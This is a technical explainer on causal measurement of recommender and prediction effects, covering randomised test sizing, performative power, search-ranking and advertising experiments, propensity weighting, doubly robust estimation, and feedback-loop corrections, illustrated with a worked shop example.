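N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

For rates of 0.40 and 0.30, this gives 175, half the earlier figure. The tables in actual tests vary around the average one, so with 175 people per group the statistic falls short about half of the time. The formula therefore gives the size for a power of about 50%, and a shop that wants 80% has to double it:

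| Rate without | Rate with | Per group, Gower-Winter and Krempl | Per group, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 175 | 350 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 675 | 1,370 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 16,300 | 33,000 |
| 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 160,000 | 328,000 |

The last row is typical of website clicks, which are rare, so a 10% improvement is a very small absolute change.

The paper derives bounds for two other models of how predictions affect outcomes, and both use the same formula with different rates. In one, a prediction has an effect only when it is wrong, as when a patient whom curative treatment would save gets palliative care instead. Let p₀ be the share of people whose desirable outcome is 0, and let γ₀ and γ₁ be the probabilities that people whose desirable outcome is 0 or 1, respectively, reach it despite a wrong prediction. The two rates are γ₁(1 − p₀) and 1 − γ₀p₀. If p₀ = 0.5 and γ₀ = γ₁ = 0.9, the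 rates are 0.45 and 0.55, and the formula gives 192 people per group.

### When the test gives no verdict

For a fixed number of people per group, some pairs of rates are too close for the test to distinguish. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these pairs the region of indistinguishability. Suppose the shop tests 500 customers per group and 30% of customers buy without a recommendation. By the paper's formula, the region then includes any purchase rate between about 24.5% and 35.8% among customers who get a recommendation. The true rate of 40% lies outside this range, but a rate only 5 points from 30% would lie inside it.

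A result that isn't significant doesn't show that recommendations are harmless. The shop learns more from a confidence interval. If the two groups of 500 customers bought at rates of 0.31 and 0.30, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about −5 to +7 percentage points, so the recommendations could be either useful or damaging. It is better to decide before the test how large an effect would change the shop's plans, and to choose the number of customers accordingly.

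Gower-Winter and Krempl draw a stricter conclusion for fields such as medicine. They say it may be inappropriate to deploy a model if its effects are subtle, random predictions would be costly or unethical, and no other method can detect the effects.

The test can also miss a large effect because it compares averages. Suppose half of a shop's customers are keen and half are indifferent, and a pushy message raises the keen customers' probability of buying from 0.50 to 0.60 but lowers the indifferent customers' from 0.10 to zero. The average would be 0.30 with or without the message, so the test would miss the effect however many customers it included, unless the shop compared the two types separately. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that, without the assumption of uniform effects, their test can show that predictions matter but not that they don't. Late or wrongly recorded outcomes can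 also cause errors.

Instead of randomising, one can deploy a model and watch for changes in its performance. Gower-Winter and Krempl compared their test with an existing method that monitors the true positive rate, the share of actual positive cases that a model identifies. In simulations where only wrong predictions had an effect, the monitoring method detected the effect less often and less consistently than their test, partly because an accurate model makes few wrong predictions. They had to rebuild the monitoring method from a written description, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to it.

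Gower-Winter and Krempl ran a test on real data using the Open Bandit Dataset from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. In part of this dataset, the site placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page at random. They dropped the centre position, treated left and right as the two predictions, and counted clicks as the outcome. They detected an effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

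The effect among men was negligible, with a phi coefficient of 0.004 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. In random samples of 100,000 impressions from the men's data, the test detected the effect only 52% of the time. It could easily miss an effect that small among women too, so the p-value of 0.87 doesn't establish that position is irrelevant for them. With samples of 1,000 impressions, using equal numbers of clicks and non-clicks raised the detection rate from 5% to 23%. But a shop can balance a sample this way only after recording the clicks, so it would still have to randomise as many impressions.

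The case study is also about the position of an item that the site was going to show anyway, so it doesn't compare recommending an item with leaving it out.

### Performative power

A randomised test measures the effect of one particular change, but a platform can usually make many. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of the most that a firm could change people's behaviour at a given moment:

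P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of people and F is the set of actions the firm can take. Person u's data are z(u) under present practice and z_f(u) if the firm takes action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the distance between them. The formula averages that distance over everyone and then takes the supremum over actions, which is the largest average any action could cause.

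In the shop, let z be 1 for a purchase and 0 for none, and suppose a recommendation persuades some customers and puts nobody off. The old policy shows the recommendation to 500 of the thousand customers. Showing it to everyone would lead 50 more customers to buy, and showing it to no one would lead 50 fewer to buy. If these are the only possible actions, the shop's performative power is 50/1,000, or 0.05.

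If the assistant can decide separately for each customer whether to show the recommendation, it could withdraw it from the 500 who now get it and give it to the other 500. Fifty customers would stop buying and fifty others would start, which doubles performative power to 0.10 while total sales stay at 350. Performative power therefore measures how much people's behaviour changes, whether or not the firm gains. In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical market, personalisation also increases a firm's power, while competitors and outside options reduce it.

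The measure also limits how much a firm can gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a firm fits its model to existing data, the model's expected loss in use will be at most 4LP above the lowest the firm could reach by taking its own influence into account. Here P is the firm's power, and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. With absolute error as the loss, L is 1, so a power of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.20. That limit is loose for forecasts between 0 and 1, so the result is most useful when P is close to zero and the firm can train its models in the ordinary way with little extra loss.

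Because P is the largest effect over all actions, an experiment with any one action gives a lower bound on P. This makes P practical to study from outside a company, since a researcher doesn't need to know the firm's goals or how its algorithm works.

### Swapping search results

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The case depended partly on how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging results. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this in *An engine not a camera* without access to Google's systems.

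The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. A repeated search kept its arrangement, so reloading the page didn't reveal the change. From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded clicks by 85 volunteers. The researchers removed unusable clicks and those from each person's first four days, which left 45,625. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

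In Google's own order, the first result received 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and by 27 percentage points when the extension swapped it with the third. When the extension swapped the second and third results, the result originally in second place lost 39% of its clicks. On Bing, swapping the top two results reduced the first result's share by 26 percentage points, but that estimate is much less certain because there were few searches.

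A forecast of the first result's clicks under a new ranking would therefore be badly wrong if it relied on ordinary logs, because the observed 43% reflects both the page's appeal and the advantage of its position. In every arrangement tested, the result placed first received the most clicks on average, but Google's original first choice received more clicks there than the other results did.

The effect was larger when several changes were combined. For searches that normally showed a shopping box, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that the first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place and the page showed both ads and the box than when it stayed first and the page showed neither. These searches were only 3.2% of the total. To illustrate the possible effect on a rival website, they suppose that 80% of its referrals come from Google and that 70% of those occur while it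 ranks in the top two. Allowing for a somewhat smaller effect in second place, they calculate that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so the sample may not be typical of search users. They also assumed that a rearranged page doesn't affect how someone behaves in later searches. They kept the changes small for this reason, and the results are lower bounds on what larger changes could do. The results apply to clicks on the results pages of that period, not to purchases.

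### How many recommendation clicks would have happened anyway

A search engine can halve a link's clicks by moving it down, but people may still reach the page another way. Likewise, some people who click a recommendation would have reached the page without it. Sharma and colleagues call these convenience clicks, because the recommendation only saves the visitor a search. They estimate that convenience clicks make up at least 75% of recommendation clicks on Amazon.

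They reached that figure by multiplying the 3% click rate from their traffic surges by the number of visits in the week before each surge. This gave the number of clicks that recommendations could have caused in an ordinary week, generously assuming that none of those visitors would have found the recommended product otherwise. It came to about a quarter of the recommendation clicks in the logs. For e-books and toys, a plain count gave a recommendation click rate above 15%, while the causal estimate was 5% or lower.

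When Sharma and colleagues fully relaxed their requirement of steady demand for the recommended product, the click rate rose from 3% to about 4%. That change is too small to make the plain count of clicks a good measure of the recommendations' effect.

Randomised trials had already suggested modest effects. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Jannach and Hegelich randomly assigned 155,000 customers of a mobile games platform to personalised or non-personalised recommendations, and found that the personalised ones led to significantly more clicks and downloads. They also estimated that personalised recommendations could have raised sales by as much as 3.6% compared with having none, but they based that estimate on an earlier period, not a randomised group. An older study of a Swiss online grocer had no comparison without recommendations, so it couldn't separate their effect from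 growing demand.

The effects in the search experiment of 2023 and 2024 look much larger than those in the Amazon result, but the two findings don't contradict each other. The experiment measured how clicks move between results on one page, whereas Sharma and colleagues estimated how many visits to a product page would disappear if its recommendations were removed. A shop that wants to know how many extra sales its assistant brings in needs the second kind of measurement.

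### Observational estimates against trials in advertising

Researchers have used Facebook's advertising trials to check directly whether careful analysis of records can replace a randomised test. In 2019, Gordon and co-authors compared several observational methods with 15 large trials. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (*Close Enough?*, 2022) repeated the comparison with 663 US trials run between November 2019 and March 2020. A typical trial lasted 30 days and included 7.3 million users.

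In each trial, Facebook randomly divided users into a test group, who could see the advertiser's campaign, and a control group, who could not. About 77% of the test group saw an ad. To imitate a company that runs a campaign without a control group, Gordon and colleagues set the control group aside and compared test-group users who saw the ad with those who did not. To adjust for differences between these two sets of users, they used more than 5,000 features, including past purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's estimates of how likely each person was to respond.

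They used two methods. Stratified propensity score matching compares people who had similar estimated probabilities of seeing the ad. Double machine learning uses flexible models to predict both who sees the ad and who responds, and corrects for some of the errors that such models introduce. The median lifts, meaning the percentage by which the ads raised each outcome, were as follows:

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
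|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The newer method did better than matching, the preferred method in the 2019 study, but its median estimate for purchases was still almost five times the experimental estimate.

Gordon and colleagues attribute this more to the data than to the models. Each time there is space for an ad, Facebook runs an auction whose winner depends on the bids and on predictions about the user at that moment. Platforms typically don't keep this information, so part of what determines who sees an ad is missing from the records. In the shop example, this is like knowing thousands of facts about each customer but not the browsing history the assistant used.

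The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also smaller when more of the test group had not seen the ad, which left more people to compare with. Gordon and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Tunuguntla did recover an experimental result from records, but he had built his own bidding system and kept the details of every bid. A shop that controls its own assistant can likewise store every input to each recommendation.

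The 663 trials cover only advertisers who had chosen to experiment, so the lifts may not apply to others. The comparison between methods is more general because it tests each method on the same campaigns. If a shop's records lack some of the assistant's inputs, that comparison is a strong reason to run at least one randomised test before trusting adjusted figures.

### A useful prediction followed by an ineffective e-mail

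Even if a forecast identifies the right people, the action that follows may not help them. *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (Dees, de Leoni and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case at UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits. Each month, about 4% of recipients receive too much, usually because they misreported their income on a form, and the agency has to reclaim the money.

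The researchers trained a model on the records of 73,153 former recipients to predict who would face a reclaim. The model was useful but far from exact. The 10% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for 19% of all reclaims. Staff then used their experience to choose an intervention, an e-mail explaining the most common mistakes.

The field experiment ran from August to October 2017 and covered 86,850 cases. The system scored 35,812 of them and sent the e-mail to the 6,747 with a predicted risk above 0.8. The reclaim rate was 3.8% with the system and 4.0% without it, a difference that was not significant. Dees and colleagues call this an A/B test but don't say that they divided the cases at random, so the comparison is weaker than the others in this section.

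They conclude that the e-mail was ineffective, but the figures don't rule out a small benefit. Only 19% of the group with the system were sent the e-mail, so a reduction of one percentage point among those people would lower the whole group's rate by about 0.2 points. Detecting a fall from 4.0% to 3.8% with 80% power would take about 147,000 cases per group. If the two groups were comparable, the 95% interval for the effect runs from a reduction of roughly 0.5 points to an increase of 0.1.

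Confounding also arises inside this field experiment, because recipients decided for themselves whether to click on a link in the e-mail. Among the 294 people who clicked, 10.9% had a reclaim the following month, compared with 6.2% of those who opened the e-mail without clicking. But half of the people who clicked had already had a reclaim, and three quarters had other income to report, which makes the form harder to fill in. The people with the most difficult forms were probably the ones who looked for help, so the difference doesn't show that clicking caused harm.

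Dees and colleagues recommend testing several interventions in quick succession, after checking past records for signs that each one works. Later work on customer retention, such as *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting*, uses the estimated effect of contacting each customer to decide whom to contact.

### Assistants that persuade

Conversational assistants can have much larger effects than any of these. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, active persuasion raised the share of participants who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. A test would need only about 29 people per group to detect a difference of that size with 80% power.

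Their design also allows a comparison with no recommendation. Because they marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, people whom the chatbot didn't influence would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Listing the sponsored books first added about 7 percentage points to that share, and listing them first with active persuasion added about 41. These participants had agreed to choose a book for a study, whereas most of the shop's customers can leave without buying anything. The shop would therefore have to run its own test to learn how many additional sales a persuasive assistant would bring.

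## Learning the effect of a recommendation from data

A shop can't run a new experiment for every forecast it needs, so it has to base many of them on records of past recommendations. How reliable those forecasts are depends mostly on how the assistant chose the recommendations and what the shop stored at the time.

### Randomised recommendations and their logs

The most useful records come from an assistant that chooses partly at random. The probability of a recommendation can differ between customers. For example, the shop's assistant could recommend the product to keen customers with probability 0.8 and to others with probability 0.2. Keen customers would still get more recommendations, but the shop could correct for this exactly if it had stored the probabilities.

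Each record should contain the customer's features, the recommendation the customer saw, its propensity and the outcome. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016), which describes a system for collecting such data, requires the software to store everything except the outcome at the moment of decision and to attach the outcome later. This sounds easy, but *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on algorithms that learn by trying out actions, warns that logging often goes wrong in practice. The two works describe these errors:

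- The log stores a feature as a link to a database that another program keeps updating. If the feature is "visits to the product page", its later value may include visits that the recommendation caused.
- The log stores the probability of the recommendation that the assistant chose, but the customer saw a different one.
- The propensity ends up among the features by accident.
- The outcome gets lost, or the software attaches it to the wrong decision. A lost purchase then looks like a customer who didn't buy.

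The probability that a conversational assistant will recommend a product, known as the propensity, is usually not readily available. The shop can instead randomize whether the assistant is allowed to recommend the product in a given conversation, and log the probability used. The forecast then describes the effect of allowing the recommendation. This effect will be smaller than the effect of making the recommendation if the assistant doesn't always recommend the product when allowed.

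### Adjusting for recorded confounders

Without stored propensities, the shop can still adjust for confounders if it has recorded them all. The standard rule for choosing which features to adjust for is the back-door criterion, which Xu and colleagues describe in their 2021 paper. None of the features may be an effect of the recommendation, and together they must block every path in the causal graph that links the recommendation to the purchase and has an arrow pointing into the recommendation. In the shop, the only such path is A ← X → Y, and comparing customers of the same type blocks it.

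The direct method turns this into an estimate. The analyst fits a model μ̂ₐ(x) of the purchase probability for customers with features x who received recommendation a, and averages its predictions over all n customers, whatever they received:

V̂(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ μ̂ₐ(Xᵢ)

In the shop, μ̂₁ is 0.60 for keen customers and 0.20 for indifferent ones, and the average is 0.40.

To forecast for only some of its customers, the shop has to use the mix of types within that group. Suppose 70% of newsletter subscribers are keen, and that subscribing makes no difference to purchases once type is known. The forecast for subscribers under do(A=1) is then 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48.

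The direct method is accurate only if its model of purchases is, and the model has the least data on the kinds of customers who rarely received the recommendation from the old assistant. This hardly matters when there are only two types of customers and a hundred indifferent ones received the recommendation. But a model with thousands of features may fit the typical recipients well and extrapolate badly to everyone else.

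An average also gives little indication of how far one customer's outcome may be from the forecast, which matters if the outcome is an amount of money. *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding* (Vovk and Wang, 2026) extends a method for constructing prediction regions to outcomes under intervention. The guarantees hold for finite samples, but only if the analyst has observed the confounder.

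### Weighting by the propensity

Inverse propensity weighting needs no model of purchases. It uses only customers who received recommendation a, and divides each outcome by that customer's propensity eₐ(Xᵢ):

V̂(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{Aᵢ=a} Yᵢ / eₐ(Xᵢ)

The term 1{Aᵢ=a} is 1 if customer i received recommendation a and 0 otherwise. A keen customer had an 80% chance of getting the recommendation, so each keen recipient stands for 1/0.8 = 1.25 keen customers. Each indifferent recipient stands for 1/0.2 = 5 indifferent ones. The shop's records contain 240 purchases by keen recipients and 20 by indifferent recipients, so the estimate is

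(240/0.8 + 20/0.2) / 1,000 = (300 + 100) / 1,000 = 0.40

For no recommendation, the propensities are 0.2 for keen customers and 0.8 for indifferent ones, so the estimate is (50/0.2 + 40/0.8) / 1,000 = 0.30. Both estimates match the interventional forecasts. The calculation uses the stored propensities but not the customer types, so an analyst who didn't know why the propensities differed would get the same answer.

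The weights can also be used to check the log. The weights of the 500 recipients should add up to the total number of customers, and they do, since 400/0.8 + 100/0.2 = 1,000. A log that wrongly gave everyone a propensity of 0.5 would also pass this check, but it would fail the same check on keen customers alone, because 400/0.5 is 800 and there are only 500 of them.

Small propensities make the estimate unstable. The table shows what would have happened if the assistant had recommended the product to fewer indifferent customers, with everything else unchanged. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true 0.40 in a sample of a thousand customers.

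| Propensity for indifferent customers | Expected number of indifferent recipients | Weight of each purchase by one of them | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 50 | 7.2 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 500 | 22.4 |

In the last row, the estimate depends largely on one customer. It is about 0.80 if that customer buys and about 0.30 if not. The method is still unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many samples, but the shop has only one sample.

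### Combining a purchase model with weights

The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method and uses weighting to correct the purchase model's errors:

V̂(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ μ̂ₐ(Xᵢ) + 1{Aᵢ=a} (Yᵢ − μ̂ₐ(Xᵢ)) / eₐ(Xᵢ) ]

Suppose the shop's purchase model ignores type and predicts 0.52 for every customer with a recommendation. It predicts 208 purchases among the 400 keen recipients, who made 240, and 52 among the 100 indifferent recipients, who made 20. The errors, actual minus predicted purchases, are +32 and −32. Dividing each error by that group's probability of receiving a recommendation gives a total of 32/0.8 − 32/0.2 = −120, or −0.12 per customer across all 1,000 customers. Adding this correction to 0.52 gives an estimate of 0.40.

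The estimator also works if the purchase model is right and the propensities are wrong, because the model's errors then average zero, so weighting them adds no bias. The table compares the three methods in the shop. The wrong purchase model predicts 0.52 for everyone, and the wrong propensities are 0.5 for everyone.

| Purchase model | Propensities | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
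| Right | Right | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), which applies the estimator to policies, points out that a company usually understands well how its own system chose its actions. Propensities are therefore often easier to get right than a model of human behaviour. The purchase model is still useful because it reduces the variance of weighting. In the shop, the right purchase model lowers the standard error only modestly, from 2.7 to 2.4 points at a propensity of 0.20 and from 7.2 to 6.5 at 0.02. The error doesn't fall further because even a perfect model can't predict which indifferent customers will buy, and the weights magnify that uncertainty too.

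A missing confounder can still bias a doubly robust estimator. An analyst who has neither the customer types nor the logged propensities is in the last row of the table, because leaving out the customer types makes both models wrong. Double machine learning also combines two such models, which is why it could still overestimate the effects of Facebook's ads.

### When the assistant leaves nothing to chance

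All three methods need overlap, and many recommenders don't provide it. A program that always shows the highest-scoring products gives every recommendation a propensity of 0 or 1. Weighting then fails visibly because it divides by zero, but the direct method's output doesn't reveal the problem.

Adjusting for more confounders can make overlap worse. Customers of the same type may have received different recommendations, but if the analyst also matches them on their last fifty page views, there may be no comparable customers left who received different ones. An analyst should therefore check the spread of propensities before any estimate. If some kinds of customers could never have received the recommendation, the shop can limit its forecast to the rest.

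Randomising a small share of recommendations solves the problem for future data. Suppose the assistant normally recommends the product to all keen customers and no indifferent ones, but tosses a coin for a randomly chosen tenth of customers. The propensities become 0.95 for keen customers and 0.05 for indifferent ones. The forecast for recommending to everyone could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80 without the coin tosses, but with them it has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points for a thousand customers and 1 point for about 22,000.

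### Forecasts that customers can see

The same difficulty arises when the forecast itself influences people. Suppose the assistant's model forecasts whether the customer will buy the product, and the assistant displays this forecast beside the product as a match score. A high score may persuade some customers to buy. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies such effects in general. One of its examples is the property website Zillow, whose price predictions affect sale prices.

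They write Ŷ for the prediction, and the quantity they want is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X=x, do(Ŷ=ŷ)]

M(x, ŷ) is the expected outcome for a customer with features x if the shop sets the prediction to ŷ. M stays the same when the shop changes its model, so the shop can evaluate a new model before deploying it by calculating the new prediction for each customer and using it as ŷ.

Let x be a customer's probability of buying if the displayed score ŷ were zero, where x is between 0.2 and 0.6, and let the true purchase probability be x + 0.5ŷ. The old model, which the shop fitted before it displayed any scores, shows ŷ = x, so customers in the records buy with probability 1.5x. An analyst who ignores the score's effect and predicts purchases from x alone will find exactly this relation.

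Now the shop installs a model whose scores are all 0.2 lower. The true purchase probabilities fall by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, but the analyst's forecast doesn't change. Under squared loss (the squared difference between forecast and outcome), the extra loss is 0.10² = 0.01.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives the general result. It assumes that the prediction's effect is linear with strength α, that both models are deterministic, and that the analyst has found the best possible forecast for the old data. The extra loss under the new model then lies between (μ/2)α²d² and (γ/2)α²d², where d² is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, and μ and γ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss function. For squared loss, μ and γ both equal 2, so the extra loss is exactly α²d², or 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 in the example. The extra loss is zero only if the predictions have no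 effect or the two models make the same predictions.

An obvious remedy is to add the displayed score to the analyst's features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this "predicting from predictions", and they prove that it fails in general if the old model was deterministic. In the example, every customer with a given x saw the same score, so these three rules fit the records equally well:

| Rule | Forecast for the old model, where ŷ = x | Forecast change if all scores fall by 0.2 |
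|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.5x | 0 |
| x + 0.5ŷ (the true rule) | 1.5x | −0.10 |
| 1.5ŷ | 1.5x | −0.30 |

No amount of data from the old model can distinguish between them. The effect is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions don't determine it uniquely. The reason is again zero propensities, since no customer had any chance of seeing a different score.

### Randomness, complexity and thresholds

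Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which the effect is identifiable after all, each with its own assumptions.

If the old model's predictions contained randomness, customers with the same features saw different scores, and the analyst can compare those customers. This requires that the old model could have given each customer any prediction the new model would give. Some systems already add random noise to protect privacy, and Laplace noise, a common choice, can produce any value. With bounded noise, the analyst can only draw conclusions about new models close to the old one. Randomisation isn't always acceptable. A lender would have to assign interest rates at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents this.

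A deterministic model can also work if it is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. The paper calls this overparameterisation. Suppose the old model displayed x² instead of x, so that purchases in the records follow x + 0.5x². If the analyst knows that the direct relation is a straight line, the curve must come from the scores, so α is 0.5. If that assumption is wrong and purchases would have followed x + 0.5x² without any scores, the records would look the same and the analyst would credit the scores with an effect they don't have. The proof also requires that the effects of the features and the prediction add together, and that the prediction's effect is linear.

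In the third situation, the model outputs a few separate values, such as "recommended" and "not recommended". Suppose the assistant recommends the product when a continuous score exceeds one half. Customers who score 0.499 and 0.501 are almost identical, so a jump in the purchase rate at the threshold is the effect of the recommendation. This is a regression discontinuity design, and it requires everything else that affects purchases to change smoothly around the threshold. To extend the result to customers far from the threshold, the analyst must also assume that the features and the recommendation contribute separately to the outcome. If a recommendation affects keen customers more than indifferent ones, that assumption is false, and the jump measures the effect only for customers with scores near one half.

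The more a new model differs from the old one, the more the forecast depends on such assumptions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using these forecasts for small changes to a model, one step at a time.

### The census experiments

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on US census data about income. They used people's real features but simulated the effect of predictions on outcomes, so they knew the true effect. They generated training data under a model fitted to the original incomes and test data under a model fitted to randomly shuffled incomes, which made the two sets of predictions very different. They compared forecasts that used the recorded prediction as a feature with forecasts that didn't.

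When the first model was linear and deterministic, adding its prediction as a feature made the forecasts worse. The fitted rule relied entirely on the prediction, like 1.5ŷ in the table above. Its test error was large no matter how weak the simulated effect was, while the error of the forecast without the prediction grew in proportion to the effect. The formulas imply that at an effect strength of 0.5, including the prediction doubled the error.

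The researchers then changed how the first model made its predictions. In separate trials, they added random noise, gave the model squared terms, and rounded its output to discrete values. In all three cases, forecasts that used the prediction did as well as forecasts trained directly on data from the new model. Without the prediction, forecast error still grew with the effect.

Even a small amount of noise was enough in a trial with 200,000 training examples and a linear relation that the analyst's method could represent exactly. With 5,000 examples, errors grew as the new model's predictions moved away from the old one's. Because the simulation guaranteed the method's assumptions, the experiments show that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for real customers.

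The method also assumes that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. Above all, it requires a record of the predictions, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say benchmark datasets rarely include. A shop should store every score it displays, even if it doesn't yet plan to study the scores' effect.

### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

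Most recommenders retrain regularly on users' reactions to their earlier recommendations. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give an example with two film viewers. One likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to recommend a drama to both, both rate it highly, so the system keeps recommending dramas and never learns how their tastes differ.

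Ordinary training pools the ratings from all rounds as if they were independent. They aren't, because earlier ratings influenced which films got a rating later. Krauth and colleagues propose a correction that they call causal adjustment for feedback loops, or CAFL. They draw a causal graph with these steps for every round:

1. The system's current estimate of everyone's preferences determines the probability of each recommendation.
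2. The recommendations and the users' true preferences determine the ratings.
3. The system updates its estimate from all recommendations and ratings so far.

True preferences are a hidden confounder in this graph because they influence both the ratings and, through past ratings, the recommendations. But they affect the next recommendation only through the system's own estimate of them, which the system has stored, so adjusting for that estimate is enough. In practice, this means dividing each rating's contribution to the training loss by the probability the system gave that recommendation at the time. The method works with many existing models because it changes only how much each rating counts in the loss.

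Plain weighting fails if a system never recommends the same item to the same person twice, because a repeat has probability zero. CAFL handles this case with three more assumptions. Recommending one item must not affect the ratings of other items or users in the same round, the reaction to a recommendation must not change over time, and every user-item pair must have had a positive probability in at least one round. The system can then use a rating from one round to fill in for rounds when that recommendation was impossible.

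Suppose there are N pairings of user and item, the system recommends one in each round, and t rounds have passed. If the weights are scaled so that a purely random recommender would give every rating a weight of 1, a rating from round s whose recommendation had probability p gets the weight

w = [ (t − s) + (N − t) / ((N − s + 1) p) ] / (N − s)

In an example with one customer, four products and two rounds, a product recommended in the first round with probability 0.7 has a weight of 0.57, while one recommended with probability 0.1 has a weight of 2. The system thus gives more weight to reactions to products it rarely recommends than to reactions to products it often recommends.

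Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL in simulations. In two environments, one of them based on real film ratings, it predicted ratings more accurately than the same algorithm without correction. A system trained on randomly chosen items was usually more accurate than CAFL. In another simulation, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error from 2.001 to 1.818, while the best earlier correction reduced it to 1.896.

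That last simulation was favourable to weighting. The 100 items ranked highest for a user were ten times as likely to be recommended as the others, but every item the user hadn't yet seen had some chance of being recommended. A system that shows only its top items would violate the assumption that every user-item pairing is possible at some point.

CAFL made the recommendations to different users less alike in the film environment but more alike in the other one. Learning from random items also made them more alike there, which suggests that feedback wasn't the cause of the similarity in that environment.

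CAFL also assumes that the graph is complete. If customers find some products through search and then rate them, or if staff promote products by hand, true preferences can influence what customers see without passing through the system's estimate. The stored probabilities then no longer describe who saw what, so the correction is incomplete.

### Studying a platform from outside

Regulators and academics often don't know the propensities and can't randomise. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, writes that experiments are difficult even for insiders, because they may require several engineering teams to modify a large system and may reduce revenue. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, ask when an outsider can learn a platform's effect from its ordinary operation over time, even if its algorithm is deterministic.

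They borrow from control theory, the study of systems that someone steers by reacting to their state. Let xₜ be a user's consumption in week t, such as the hours of video watched in each category, and let uₜ be the platform's recommendations. The model is

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁)

Consumption xₜ depends on last week's consumption, last week's recommendations uₜ₋₁ and an outside shock ξₜ, such as a news event or a new trend. The platform reacts to current consumption and carries over part of its previous recommendations. The aim is to estimate how expected consumption would differ if last week's recommendations were set to u rather than u′, which is E[xₜ | do(uₜ₋₁=u)] − E[xₜ | do(uₜ₋₁=u′)].

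An outsider who adjusted for all past consumption and recommendations would find no overlap, because that history determines what the platform recommends next, so users with the same history get the same recommendations. Cheng and colleagues show that in their model it is enough to adjust for last week's consumption. Suppose two people each watched ten hours of cooking videos last week, but one has been doing so for a month and the other has just started. The platform carries over its earlier choices, so it recommends more cooking videos to the long-time viewer. Any difference in their average viewing this week is then the effect of the recommendations.

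Two conditions make such comparisons possible for every level of consumption and every recommendation. First, shocks must occur in two consecutive weeks, each able to move consumption to any level. The earlier shock makes the platform's past recommendations differ between users, and the later one lets users with different past recommendations reach the same consumption. Second, the platform must be responsive, meaning roughly that its recommendations change whenever consumption does and that the right consumption could produce any recommendation. Cheng and colleagues prove that a single shock is not enough in general.

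If all the relations are linear, an outsider can make up for a missing shock by observing more weeks. In one dimension, the model is xₜ = axₜ₋₁ + buₜ₋₁ + ξₜ and uₜ = cxₜ + duₜ₋₁, where x is consumption, u is the recommendation, and b is the effect of the recommendation on the next week's consumption. If d is zero, recommendations are always c times consumption, so the data determine only the sum a + bc. With c = 1, a sum of 0.7 could mean a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, or a = 0.7 and b = 0. If neither c nor d is zero, one shock and records from at least two earlier weeks are enough to identify b.

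The weak point is the assumption that only last week matters. The long-time viewer of cooking videos may have formed a habit and might watch more than the newcomer even with the same recommendations. Cheng and colleagues reply that the analyst can include lasting habits and interests in xₜ. This is possible in principle, but each addition makes it harder to find two comparable users.

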